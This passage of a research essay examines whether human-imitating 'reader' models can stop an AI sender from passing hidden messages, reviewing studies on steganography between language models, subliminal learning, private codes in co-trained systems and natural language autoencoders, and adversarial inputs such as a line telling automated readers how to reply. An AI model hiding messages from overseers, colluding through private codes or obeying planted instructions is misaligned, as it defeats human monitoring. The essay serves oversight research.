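Unfamiliar tasks were much harder. On new participants in familiar experiments, the eight models that Oh and Gobet mainly compared differed in loss by only 0.04 bits per choice. On 18 new experiments, the gap between the best and the worst was 0.35 bits. The entropy of the human choices is the same for every model, so a difference in loss is a difference in KL(h‖q). Since the best model's divergence can't be below zero, the worst model's was at least about 0.35 bits per choice on the new experiments. On the familiar experiments, all 14 models beat the best model without this training, but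 only three did on the new ones.

Size mattered little on familiar experiments, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, but larger models were clearly better on new ones. As a reader, a small model has the advantage that it is probably worse at decoding hidden messages, but it is also more likely to respond unlike a human to texts that differ from those it was trained on.

A model can also predict human choices well without behaving like a human when it acts on its own. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, gave Centaur a task with two options, one of which paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and swapped the rates after 50 trials. Centaur was better than Llama at predicting the next choice in a sequence produced by a standard learning model. When it had to build on its own earlier choices, it adapted only weakly to the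 swap, and in some runs it never switched.

Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur's own choices were human-like in a different task, which tests how people balance exploring with exploiting what they know. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's choices in the same task were not human-like. The disagreement matters because the reader is trained to predict each token of a reply from the human-written text before it, but in use it has to continue from text it wrote itself.

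### Shortcuts in the training data

A model may also learn to respond to a word choice that no person responds to. Suppose one company's reports always say "began" and its managers tend to reply "Great", while another's say "started" and its managers tend to reply "Good". None of the managers cares about the word, but in the combined data it predicts the reply. A model trained on this data can lower its loss by responding to "began" with "Great". If a sender then hides a bit in the choice between "began" and "started", the model will pass it on with some reliability.

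Critics say Centaur relies on related shortcuts. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, found that removing the task instructions reduced its accuracy only slightly. Ding compared such a model to an overprepared student who has learned tricks for guessing the answers. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, he pointed out that this guessing can go unnoticed if the tricks also work in the test.

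Oh and Gobet confirmed on 27 experiments that the instructions mattered little. Without them, their models kept 84% of their advantage over chance. But when Oh and Gobet also replaced what participants had seen and been told with vague placeholders such as "a shape", the predictions became slightly worse than chance. So the models relied on the content of the experiments. This is evidence against the crudest shortcuts, but it doesn't show that the models ignored incidental details of wording.

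Randomising the wording of the training texts would help. If a program chose between "began" and "started" at random before each manager read the report, the word would no longer predict which company the manager worked for. Like the tests of rewordings, this works only for the features that someone thought to randomise.

### What language models notice that readers do not

A human-imitating reader starts out as an ordinary language model, and such models now predict text much better than people do. Researchers can see the difference in reading times. People take longer to read words they find hard to predict, so a model's surprisal for each word (minus the logarithm of its probability) should help predict how long people spend on it. For many years, models that were better at predicting words were also better at predicting reading times.

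*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) showed that this no longer held. It tested 17 models from three families against data from 181 people reading stories and 10 people reading newspaper editorials. In each family, the smallest model fitted the reading times best, and the fit got steadily worse with size. The larger models particularly underestimated the time people spend on nouns, including names, and adjectives. A model can often predict these words from memorised facts that most readers don't know.

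The amount of training matters too. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that most models of modern size fit best after about two billion tokens of training and then diverge from people. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, blame two kinds of memory:

- Long-term memory: an English-speaking child has typically come across at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while developers train models on as many as 15 trillion and the models retain much more of what they see.
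- Short-term memory: a language model can look back at the exact words of a text thousands of words later. When a passage is repeated, a model may predict the repeat almost perfectly, which people can't do.

The second kind is more relevant to hidden messages. A manager who finishes the status report has probably forgotten whether the migration "began" or "started". The reader model still has access to the word when it writes its reply, and its design doesn't prevent the word from affecting that reply.

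The explanation is uncertain. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) argues that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics about which words tend to follow each other, while the predictions of advanced models reflect more than these. The pattern is also not universal. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on Chinese text and found that larger models fitted reading times worse for news reports but better for a detective novel.

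Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, found that the difference depends partly on which part of the model the predictions come from. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers usually take its predictions from the last one. When Kuribayashi and colleagues took them from earlier layers, larger models fitted human data as well as smaller ones or better. This suggests that a large model may contain a more human-like predictor, which training on human replies could perhaps draw on.

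Reading times are only indirect evidence about replies, because a model can predict the next word better than a person does and still give the same reply to the report. But the results show that language models don't start with human limitations, so training has to teach the reader model not to act on much of what it can detect.

Oh and Linzen propose building more human-like memory into the models, for example by training on less text or by weakening access to earlier words. Some of these changes already help models predict human reading times. A reader model that lost the exact wording after a sentence or two would be safer than one that had merely learned to ignore it, because no later input could make it use that wording. But it would forget details that a careful human reader would go back and check.

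The choice of starting model matters too. Developers usually turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant by training it further. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested many models on nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 people. The further training almost always made models worse at predicting these responses. The average drop was small, but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Telling a model a participant's age, gender and other details barely changed how well it predicted that person's responses.

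Asking a chatbot to reply like a busy manager is therefore a poor substitute for training it on managers' replies. Further training can help when its purpose is imitation. Centaur, for example, did better than its starting model by an average of 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it had not been trained on.

### Decoding without a shared scheme

A capable model might decode a hidden message even if no one taught it the code. If the message were a request to approve a report, the model might act on it, which a person who saw nothing unusual could not do.

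In *Early signs of steganographic capabilities in frontier LLMs*, Zolkowski and colleagues (2025) tested whether leading models could pass encoded messages to each other while a monitor checked for them. They counted a transmission as failed whenever the decoder didn't recover the original message. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out that this can happen either because the encoder didn't put the message into the text or because the decoder failed to extract it.

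To separate the two, Tailor and colleagues had three small commercial models write 7,200 texts with hidden messages, then used a program to check whether each message was there. The encoder and decoder both received a general encoding rule, but it often didn't specify how the code should appear in the text. In 706 texts, the program recovered the message from patterns the rule didn't specify. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 675 of these.

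The models differed greatly in how well they could read such patterns. In one set of 158 texts, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4 mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. However, Gemini had written 153 of the texts, so it may have had an advantage.

Tailor and colleagues then split decoding into two stages. The decoder first has to extract the right symbols from the text and then has to turn them into a message. They tested the two weaker decoders on 72 texts by Gemini:

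| What the decoder received | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The text and the general rule | 5 of 72 | 16 of 72 |
| Instructions for extracting the symbols as well | 57 of 72 | 30 of 72 |
| The correct symbols | 56 of 72 | 72 of 72 |

The main obstacle was therefore extraction. A model that fails to decode a message might succeed after a short hint, so its failure is weak evidence that it could not respond to it.

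Some of the successes may have been partly guesswork. When the researchers changed one character of a hidden message, Gemini returned the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases and the altered one in only four. It seems to have corrected the change as if it were a typo. Such corrections would help a decoder recover an ordinary phrase, but not a random encryption key.

These decoders knew the general rule, but in a harder test they had to work out the method themselves. Researchers gave models a list of numbers to use as a shared key and let the encoder choose how to hide the message. OpenAI's o3-mini was good at this, and DeepSeek and Gemini models decoded its messages as well as another copy of o3-mini did. So a reader from a different developer might also decode such a message.

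Using the same model to encode and decode helped more when the encoder also had to invent the key. GPT-4.1 decoded about half of the messages it had encoded correctly, and other models did worse. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on texts mentioning a particular term, it tended to choose that term as its key, and no other model could decode its messages. This suggests that developers should avoid using a copy of the sender, or a closely related model, as the reader. It also shows that a receiver with a training history similar to the sender's may read a message that the reader and every human overseer would miss.

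All of these models were asked to decode messages. The reader in the proposal would have no such instruction, and its training would reward replies that showed no sign of having found a message. The tests therefore show what a reader might be able to decode, but not whether it would do so under those conditions.

### Subliminal learning and the choice of base model

Models can also pick up information from text that looks meaningless to people. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the method:

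1. Tell a teacher model that it loves cats.
2. Ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. Remove every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a student model on the remaining answers, without telling it anything about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes answers "cat" much more often than before. A person who read the numbers would find nothing about cats in them.

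Cloud and colleagues found this effect when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when their base models had been trained from different random starting parameters. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a small training step on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting parameters towards the teacher. Roughly, the parameter change that gave the teacher a preference for cats also slightly changed the numbers it produced. Training a student with the same starting parameters to produce those numbers tends to give it the same preference.

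Tang and colleagues later showed that a shared starting point helps a lot but isn't necessary. They repeated the experiment with small models whose history they could control. The table shows how often the student preferred the animal more strongly than every student in a control group did, and how much its preference typically rose in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
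|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Part of the signal was very simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched the teacher's only in how often each number came first in an answer. 40–92% of the effect remained in one family of models, and 5–36% in another.

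Choosing an unrelated model offers less protection if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. With that method, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and sharing a base model did not consistently increase transfer. This is a reason to be careful with the training method that uses the correct direction of the KL divergence.

Subliminal learning is also fragile. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard method worked well in only one of four models. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect disappeared under full training, in which all the parameters are trained. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that full training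 usually prevented the effect, while more data made it stronger. Tang and colleagues produced the effect with full training, but in a small model.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student trained to like wolves mentioned them in 98% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, and in 1% with a different one. A reader model would probably have the same system prompt in training and in use, so this dependence would probably not protect it.

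Reading the sender's texts does not cause subliminal learning, because the reader's parameters don't change while it is in use. The risk comes from training the reader on text that the sender or a related model wrote. Human replies are expensive, so developers may be tempted to have a model generate most of the training replies. The reader could then acquire some of that model's tendencies even if every reply looked human. Developers can avoid this by training on replies that people wrote and applying the loss only to those replies.

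The results favour a base model that is unrelated to the sender and has not been turned into an assistant. Training all of its parameters would probably be safer than using LoRA, the method used for both Centaur and the models of Oh and Gobet. Neither choice guarantees that the reader will ignore what people ignore. Tang and colleagues mention two other studies in which preferences passed between different model families through ordinary text, even after filtering, so an unrelated base model reduces the risk but does not remove it.

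## What happens when the sender and the reader are trained together

Training a reader model only on human replies doesn't reward it for picking up a hidden message. This changes if developers then train the reader and the sender toward a shared objective (co-training), for example by rewarding both when the reader's reply leads to a good outcome. Developers might do this just to get more useful replies, but each model can then adapt to the other, and the two can develop a private code that nobody intended.

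### How a code can grow from an accident

Suppose the system that writes the status reports can tell whether tomorrow's check will finish on time, but its developers penalise predictions because earlier ones were unreliable. The reader replies either "Tell me tomorrow" or "Tell me on Friday", and both models earn a reward if the reader picks the right day. The check is late half the time, so at first the reader can only guess.

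Now suppose that, by chance, the system writes "began" instead of "started" 51% of the time when the check will be on time and 49% of the time when it will be late. Also by chance, the reader replies "Tell me tomorrow" 51% of the time after "began" and 49% of the time after "started". If a is the sender's bias and b is the reader's (here both are 0.01), the probability that the reader picks the right day is

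2 × [½(½ + a)(½ + b) + ½(½ − a)(½ − b)] = ½ + 2ab,

or 50.02%. The slope of this probability is 2b with respect to a, and 2a with respect to b. Training therefore strengthens the sender's bias in proportion to the reader's, and the reader's in proportion to the sender's.

If each round of training adds a tenth of each model's bias to the other's, both biases grow by 10% per round. The reader then picks the right day 50.9% of the time after 20 rounds, 56% after 30 and more than 99% after 41. Someone who checked only the first 20 rounds would probably conclude that nothing was happening. If the two biases start out in opposite directions, the stronger one determines which word ends up meaning "on time".

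*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) traces the idea to David Lewis's signalling games, in which a signal means only what the two players' shared convention makes it mean. In the example, "began" comes to mean "on time" only to these two models.

Without the penalty on predictions, the system could earn the same reward by writing "the check will be late", which a reader trained on English could interpret at once. Training would probably produce that solution long before it produced a code.

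### What freezing the reader prevents

If developers stop updating the reader's parameters, b can't grow, which blocks one half of the loop. When b is zero, the sender gets no extra reward from any bias of its own, so no code develops.

Even if the reader is frozen, the sender can still learn to exploit any biases the reader already has. Suppose the reader favours "tomorrow" 55% of the time after "began" and 45% after "started". The sender will learn to use "began" to signal tomorrow and "started" to signal the other day, and the reader will pick the right day 55% of the time. The reader's biases don't grow, but the sender can keep looking for texts that bring out stronger ones.

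In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) showed a speaker model three images of coloured shapes and trained it to describe one so that a listener model could pick it out. They had first trained the listeners on descriptions such as "blue circle" and frozen them before training the speaker.

With a vocabulary of 15 words, the speaker succeeded 90% of the time on new images with the listener it had trained with, and 80% with other listeners. When the vocabulary was about 51,000 tokens, it succeeded 94% of the time with the training listener but only 36% with others, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The speaker had found nonsense that the frozen listener happened to interpret with high confidence, and only 1% of the tokens it used appear in ordinary descriptions of the shapes.

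Averaging up to 30 separately trained listeners, instead of using just one, closed the gap between familiar and new listeners. The listeners agreed about ordinary descriptions but disagreed about nonsense, so the speaker gained little by producing nonsense. The share of ordinary tokens rose to 48%. Simulating a group by randomly switching off parts of one listener didn't help.

These listeners chose among images rather than imitating human replies, but the same precautions would suit a reader model. Developers could train the sender with several independently trained readers, then use a reader that the sender had never trained with.

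If they need to keep training the reader, they could instead penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour. Reinforcement learning often includes such a penalty, the KL divergence KL(q‖h), where h now stands for the original model's replies instead of people's. The bound on the wording leak requires the divergence in this direction, and the penalty applies to texts the sender actually writes. If the original reader ignored wording and the penalty kept the average divergence below 0.01 bits per reply, 1,000 replies could leak at most 10 bits through the wording.

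Neither precaution affects a receiver who learns alongside the sender. In the recipe example, a frozen reader would still repeat "leek soup", and the sender and receiver could gradually settle on what each recipe stands for.

A model with frozen parameters can also learn from earlier exchanges if it remembers them. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents learned over repeated interactions to pass on private information, even when another model reworded their messages. A receiver without their history stayed near chance. The reader should therefore start each text with no memory of the sender's previous ones.

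### Photographs hidden in maps

An early example of co-trained networks hiding information comes from images. CycleGAN is a method for translating between two kinds of image without matched examples. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, used it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network, F, turned photographs into maps, and another, G, turned maps into photographs. Training had two goals:

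- The outputs should look real. Two further networks, called discriminators, learned to tell generated images from real ones, and F and G learned to fool them.
- A photograph x should survive the round trip. The training program penalised the difference between x and G(F(x)).

These goals conflict, because many different photographs correspond to the same map. A map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so G should have to guess them. But G reproduced these details almost perfectly. In one case it restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although that part of the map looked plain grey.

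F had hidden the missing details in tiny variations in the map's colours, which became visible when the researchers increased the contrast. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to see, damaged the reconstruction nearly as badly as far stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction.

F acted as the sender and G as the reader, and both contributed to the code. Chu and colleagues measured how much they had to alter a map to make G produce a photograph of their choice. The change needed shrank as training went on, so G was becoming more sensitive to hidden signals while F learned to write them. If G had been frozen at the start, F could have exploited only the sensitivity G already had.

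The researchers suggested adding a separate place for the extra information, such as a fourth colour channel in the map, so that F would no longer need to hide it. This is like letting the database system output its prediction openly.

### Two attempts to train a one-bit signal in text

A network can strengthen a hidden signal in an image a little at a time because pixel values vary smoothly. Text consists of separate words, and early attempts to train a hidden signal into it failed. Fabien Roger's *Some negative steganography results* describes two of these attempts.

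In the first experiment, GPT-2 Large continued film reviews that researchers had labelled "red" or "blue" at random. GPT-2 received the label, and a second model, BERT, had to predict it from the continuation alone. Reinforcement learning rewarded GPT-2 when BERT was right, while BERT trained on the new texts. After 200 steps, BERT still predicted the label no better than chance.

Two checks showed that the training could work on easier tasks. When Roger first planted a few colour-related words in the training reviews, GPT-2 learned to use them more often and BERT learned to recognise them. GPT-2 also quickly learned to write more positive reviews when rewarded for that.

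Ryan Greenblatt ran the second experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The sender was given the user's age group (over or under 40), and a fine-tuned copy predicted it from the sender's answers. Greenblatt kept the answers that the copy classified correctly and in which GPT-4 Turbo detected no obvious hint, fine-tuned the sender on them, and repeated the process. Performance levelled off after six rounds, and the copy never did significantly better than chance. When Greenblatt allowed obvious hints, its accuracy exceeded 70%.

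Roger warned that these were quick experiments and that better training would very likely succeed. A commenter added that neither experiment included a version known to produce steganography, so the failures might be due to the training method. Greenblatt agreed that the second method was quite weak.

Later in 2024, *Hidden in Plain Text*, by Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, reported success. The abstract of *Emergence of Steganography Between Large Language Models* describes one model that summarised job applicants' cover letters and another that decided whom to select. The summariser knew a sensitive fact that had correlated with being a good candidate in the past, but was not allowed to pass it on.

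Mathew and colleagues trained the models either with ordinary reinforcement learning, which changed their parameters, or by repeatedly revising the strategies in their prompts, which left the parameters unchanged. With both methods, the summaries came to signal the sensitive fact, although nobody had asked for a hidden message. This happened even with a paraphraser between the two models.

Roger and Mathew's team discussed why their results differed. Roger thought Mathew's team had a better training set-up. Roger also noted that people could easily understand the codes the team found, and suspected that training had strengthened existing links between the wording and the hidden information. A summariser may describe some groups of applicants slightly differently from the outset, whereas a random colour has no connection with a film review. In the status report example, a sender that started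 with a bias of 0.1 would develop a nearly perfect code in about 24 rounds, even if the reader started with no bias. If both started with a bias of 0.01, it would take 41 rounds.

The team agreed that this was a possible explanation but had not tested it in their final set-up. They had, however, run two early experiments in a different setting:

- With the sender frozen and the receiver still learning, there was some evidence of a small signal in the sender's texts (the sender in this test was GPT-2).
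- With the receiver frozen and the sender still learning, the sender's reward showed no meaningful increase.

The second result supports freezing the reader, but it comes from a preliminary test in which the reader had no bias the sender could exploit. The result might differ with a stronger sender or a reader with more biases.

Existing links may not explain every success. In some runs on the team's gender dataset, the receiver did no better than chance for a while, then suddenly improved. The team thought a random difference between batches of text might have started the code in those runs. The growing biases in the status-report example produce a similar curve.

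Mathew and colleagues also used the prompt-revision method to attack defences in question answering and coding. Strategies regularly got past a model that only inspected the outputs. Adding a paraphraser made longer messages less reliable, especially if the paraphraser knew the context, but the inspector and paraphraser together didn't reliably stop even a one-bit message. One learner wrote the strategies for both sender and receiver, which made agreeing on a code easier than it would be for two models trained separately. Some pairs also stopped doing their original task well, in settings where task performance wasn't measured.

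### Natural language autoencoders

The largest published test of co-training through readable text comes from Anthropic. A language model's internal state at each token is a list of numbers, called an activation, which people can't read directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a way to turn activations into English.

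A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two modules, both based on the model under study. The activation verbalizer takes an activation h and writes an explanation z, and the activation reconstructor tries to recover h from z alone. The verbalizer corresponds to the sender and the reconstructor to the reader, although the reconstructor outputs numbers and was not trained to imitate people.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and reconstructed activations:

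L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²],

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is. The results are usually given as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 − L/V, where V is the average squared distance between the activations and their mean. Always guessing the mean scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

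This loss doesn't require z to be true or even readable, so the team gave both modules a human-like starting point. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write short summaries of text passages, focusing on what a language model would use to predict the next words. The verbalizer then learned to produce the summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. The summaries are in ordinary English, but a model wrote them, so this differs from training on human replies. During the later joint training, a KL penalty discouraged the verbalizer from drifting from its starting point.

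After this preparation, the fraction of variance explained was usually 0.3–0.4. Joint training raised it to 0.6–0.8 for NLAs based on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and the explanations generally became more informative. But in some early runs without the preparation, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstruction score kept rising, so the two modules were passing information through text that no person could read.

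To look for subtler codes, the team changed the finished explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French caused only small losses, which did not grow during training. Summarising them in two or three sentences or removing contradictory claims caused much larger losses, which may have grown during training. Those edits also remove ordinary information, so the larger losses are not clear evidence of a code.

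In another experiment, the reconstructor seemed to interpret words by their ordinary meaning. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet about a carrot, the explanation suggested that it was planning to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, adjusted related words to match, and used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations. When they added the difference between the two to the model's own activation, the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

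Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless warn that, with enough optimisation pressure, the training would probably produce steganography. The writing had already become worse during their runs.

Later work supports the warning about optimisation, although it did not find a code. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. After the first 100 training steps, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less useful for working out when a book was written or which method the model had used for a maths problem. They suggest that longer training may replace information useful to people with information more useful for reconstruction.

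### Testing for a private code

Two other studies looked for private codes in NLAs and reached different results. Denamganaï had an unrelated model rewrite the explanations from one released NLA while preserving their meaning. This moved the reconstructed activation only 2.1% as far as substituting a different activation's explanation would. So this NLA didn't appear to rely on private wording.

The explanations were still poor evidence about details. In all 320 comparisons, the reconstructor matched an activation with its own explanation rather than another activation's. But when Denamganaï made a single claim in an explanation false, the reconstructor matched the activation with the original explanation rather than the altered one only 60% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance in a sample of 35.

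*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found private codes in small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes. Each scene came from a template with blanks for details, so Dingeto knew which details a true explanation would contain. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer filled some blanks with false details that the reconstructor relied on. For example, if the verbalizer always wrote "lamp" when the scene contained a mirror, the reconstructor could learn that "lamp" means a mirror. In one marketplace run, the code used a blank whose true value the model had not yet read.

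Dingeto exposed the codes by swapping in a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer. The share of code-carrying details that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True details kept their effect, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse.

A paraphrase test could easily miss such a code, because rewording "there is a lamp in the room" as "the room contains a lamp" preserves both the false claim and the code. Starting the modules on correct, human-like descriptions didn't prevent the codes either. The codes disappeared when Dingeto trained the underlying model to keep the relevant details easy to read from its activations. New verbalizers then stated those details correctly, which again suggests that codes develop where plain statements don't get the full reward.

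By contrast, Dingeto's audit of a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B found that only about 2% of the specific claims had a detectable effect on reconstruction. This is a lower bound, because the test missed many claims that did have an effect. The reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto hid the main content words, so it depended mostly on the general topic.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also reports that a good reconstruction score is little evidence that an NLA's claims are true. It compares two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one trained from normal summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. The first reached a fraction of variance explained of 0.70 and the second reached 0.68, although Claude judged 99.3% of the second NLA's claims implausible.

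This could be a private code, but a simpler explanation is that the reconstructor may rely on what the false summaries got right. They usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and an NLA started from only the final paragraph of each normal summary still reached 0.67. The false claims might also vary with the original text in a way the reconstructor can learn, much as numbers can carry a preference in subliminal learning. Testing the false summaries with an independently trained reconstructor would help separate these possibilities.

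If developers have kept training a human-like reader with the sender, they can test for a hidden code by replacing that reader with one trained only on human replies. If the replies become much less useful for the task, the sender and the old reader may have developed a code. The old reader may also just have become better at the task, so the developers would need to check which texts cause the difference.

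### Putting paraphrasers in the training loop

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used paraphrasing to check their NLAs after training. Florian Dietz proposed using it during training as well. One or more models unrelated to Claude would reword each explanation before it reached the reconstructor, so the verbalizer would receive no reward for a code that the rewording destroyed. Dietz thought this would take little compute compared with the rest of the training, and that a misaligned model could not both keep its secret code and receive the higher reward.

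In the status-report example, a paraphraser that picks "began" or "started" without regard to the original word prevents a code from developing. The reader is right half the time whatever a and b are, so training doesn't increase either. A paraphraser that keeps the original word half the time and otherwise picks at random only slows the code down. The reader is then right with probability ½ + ab, so the biases grow by 5% per round instead of 10%, and a code takes about 80 rounds to develop instead of 41. At that point the reader picks the right day 75% of the time, and the sender could improve on this by repeating the signal in several words.

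The main objection is that the verbalizer might learn to hide information in the meaning of its explanations. Paraphrasers would preserve such a code, so surviving a paraphrase would no longer be evidence that the explanation was honest. Dietz replied that a model would be unlikely to find such a code that every paraphraser reliably preserved.

That reply is too optimistic, because paraphrasers are meant to preserve meaning. In the loan experiment by Anwar and colleagues, the choice to present the same facts in a good or bad light survived even aggressive paraphrasing every time. Dingeto's false details would probably survive too, and the signals that Mathew and colleagues observed developed with a paraphraser in place. Using several unrelated paraphrasers would still help against codes in wording, since a code would have to survive the different ways they all reword text.

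Image researchers have tried to stop networks from hiding information in their outputs. StarGAN, a face-editing network, is trained with a round-trip penalty like CycleGAN's, which applies when reversing an edit fails to restore the original image. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (Gao, Wei and colleagues, 2021) reports that wrinkles and moles disappeared when StarGAN added glasses to a face but returned when it removed them, because the network had hidden these details in the edited image. Gao and colleagues tried blurring, flipping and rotating the edited images during training, but the network still found a way to satisfy the penalty without showing the details.

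These changes may have been the wrong kind. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (2019) proposed adding random noise about as strong as the hidden signal, which targets the signal more directly. Gao and colleagues instead passed the original image's fine detail directly to the last part of the network, so that the detail didn't have to be hidden, and added a discriminator that checked for realistic detail.

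### Is it enough to look human?

Another way to discourage private codes is to penalise messages that don't look human-written. The contest entry by Krakovna, Varma and Kumar relied partly on this. In their design, a reporter sees the first part of the video of the vault and answers questions about it. A predictor can ask any number of questions, but has to predict the rest of the video from the answers alone. The reporter also trains on questions and answers from people, to keep its language natural.

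As in the other entries of this kind, honest answers were supposed to help the second model most. But the two models train together, so they could develop a code. The entry's proposed remedies were to penalise long or highly variable answers and to add a discriminator that learns to tell the models' exchanges from human ones. The discriminator provides the same kind of penalty that keeps CycleGAN's maps looking realistic.

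CycleGAN's discriminators didn't prevent it from hiding a signal in tiny colour variations. A better discriminator would probably have noticed them. But even a perfect discriminator can only make the models' messages follow the same distribution as human messages, and a hiding method that is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense already does that.

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* shows how much choice can remain among natural sentences. One type of speaker learned only to choose among 20 captions for an image, which came from a separate model trained on human captions and then frozen. Every message was therefore something the caption model would write, but a choice among 20 different captions can carry up to 4.3 bits. The researchers expected a fixed listener to cause less drift from ordinary language than one trained jointly with the speaker.

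Penalising variable answers partly addresses this problem by discouraging needless variation in a reporter's phrasing. But honest answers also vary with the facts, and the penalty applies equally to a bit of honest information and a hidden bit. A strong penalty could therefore make the answers less useful for predicting the video. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar thought this loss might be small if simple answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room, are enough to predict it well. They agreed that the penalty does not solve the general problem of a code hidden in the choice among plausible answers.

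Checking the meaning of messages against something outside the conversation may work better than checking their style. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) studied two translation models that trained together and communicated in English. Rewarding messages that a language model scored as good English reduced the drift somewhat, but the messages still didn't keep their intended meaning. Also requiring the messages to match images preserved their meaning best and improved the translations. Developers could similarly compare the claims in status reports with the database logs, although this would not catch a code that uses only true statements.

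## Inputs designed to make the reader respond as no human would

Even a frozen reader responds to some texts as no person would, and the sender can search for those texts. They are adversarial inputs, meaning inputs designed to make a model respond in a way its makers did not intend.

### Average agreement and the worst case

Suppose the reader responds like a manager to all but one in a million of the texts a sender could write. Developers who compare it with real managers on 10,000 reports have about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. But a sender with its own copy of the reader can try a few million texts, find one that causes a failure and use it every day. The bound on an imitator's leak doesn't protect against this, because it depends on the texts the sender actually uses.

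In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) measured a gap between how image classifiers and people label images. They used four classifiers trained to resist small changes to pixels. A search program generated 1,008 images on which two of the classifiers disagreed, with one choosing "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the same two labels, with ten people judging each image.

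The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85–87% of the time. Each classifier predicted it only 49–51% of the time on images aimed at that classifier. The two classifiers targeted by each image always disagreed, so every human choice matched exactly one of them, and the average over all four had to be 50%. Even so, a classifier that chose as people do would have scored about 86%, and none of the four came close. On images aimed at the other classifiers, the same four matched people 65–72% of the time. A model can therefore look much more human on a test that attacks some other model than it does under direct attack.

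### Three ways the reader can fail

- **It repeats a hidden message.** The status report could contain characters that don't show up on a screen and that spell GO, and the reader could put the word in its reply.
- **It obeys an instruction that a person would ignore.** A line at the bottom of the report might ask automated readers to start their replies with a particular word. A manager would skip it.
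- **It gives a distorted account.** The report states plainly that the migration failed, and the reader replies that this is good news.

The first two can leak a lot of information. The third leaks nothing if the reader distorts every report the same way, but it still misleads whoever relies on the reply. If the sender can turn the distortion on and off, it can also send one bit per report.

In all three cases, the number of possible responses still limits how much the sender can get through.

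### Patterns that people cannot see

Many adversarial inputs seem to work because models rely on patterns that predict the right answer but that people don't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this idea on a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

1. Take a photograph of a dog, for example, and pick another class at random, such as "cat".
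2. Change the pixels very slightly, so that an ordinary classifier calls it a cat.
3. Label it "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Train a new classifier on many such images and test it on normal photographs.

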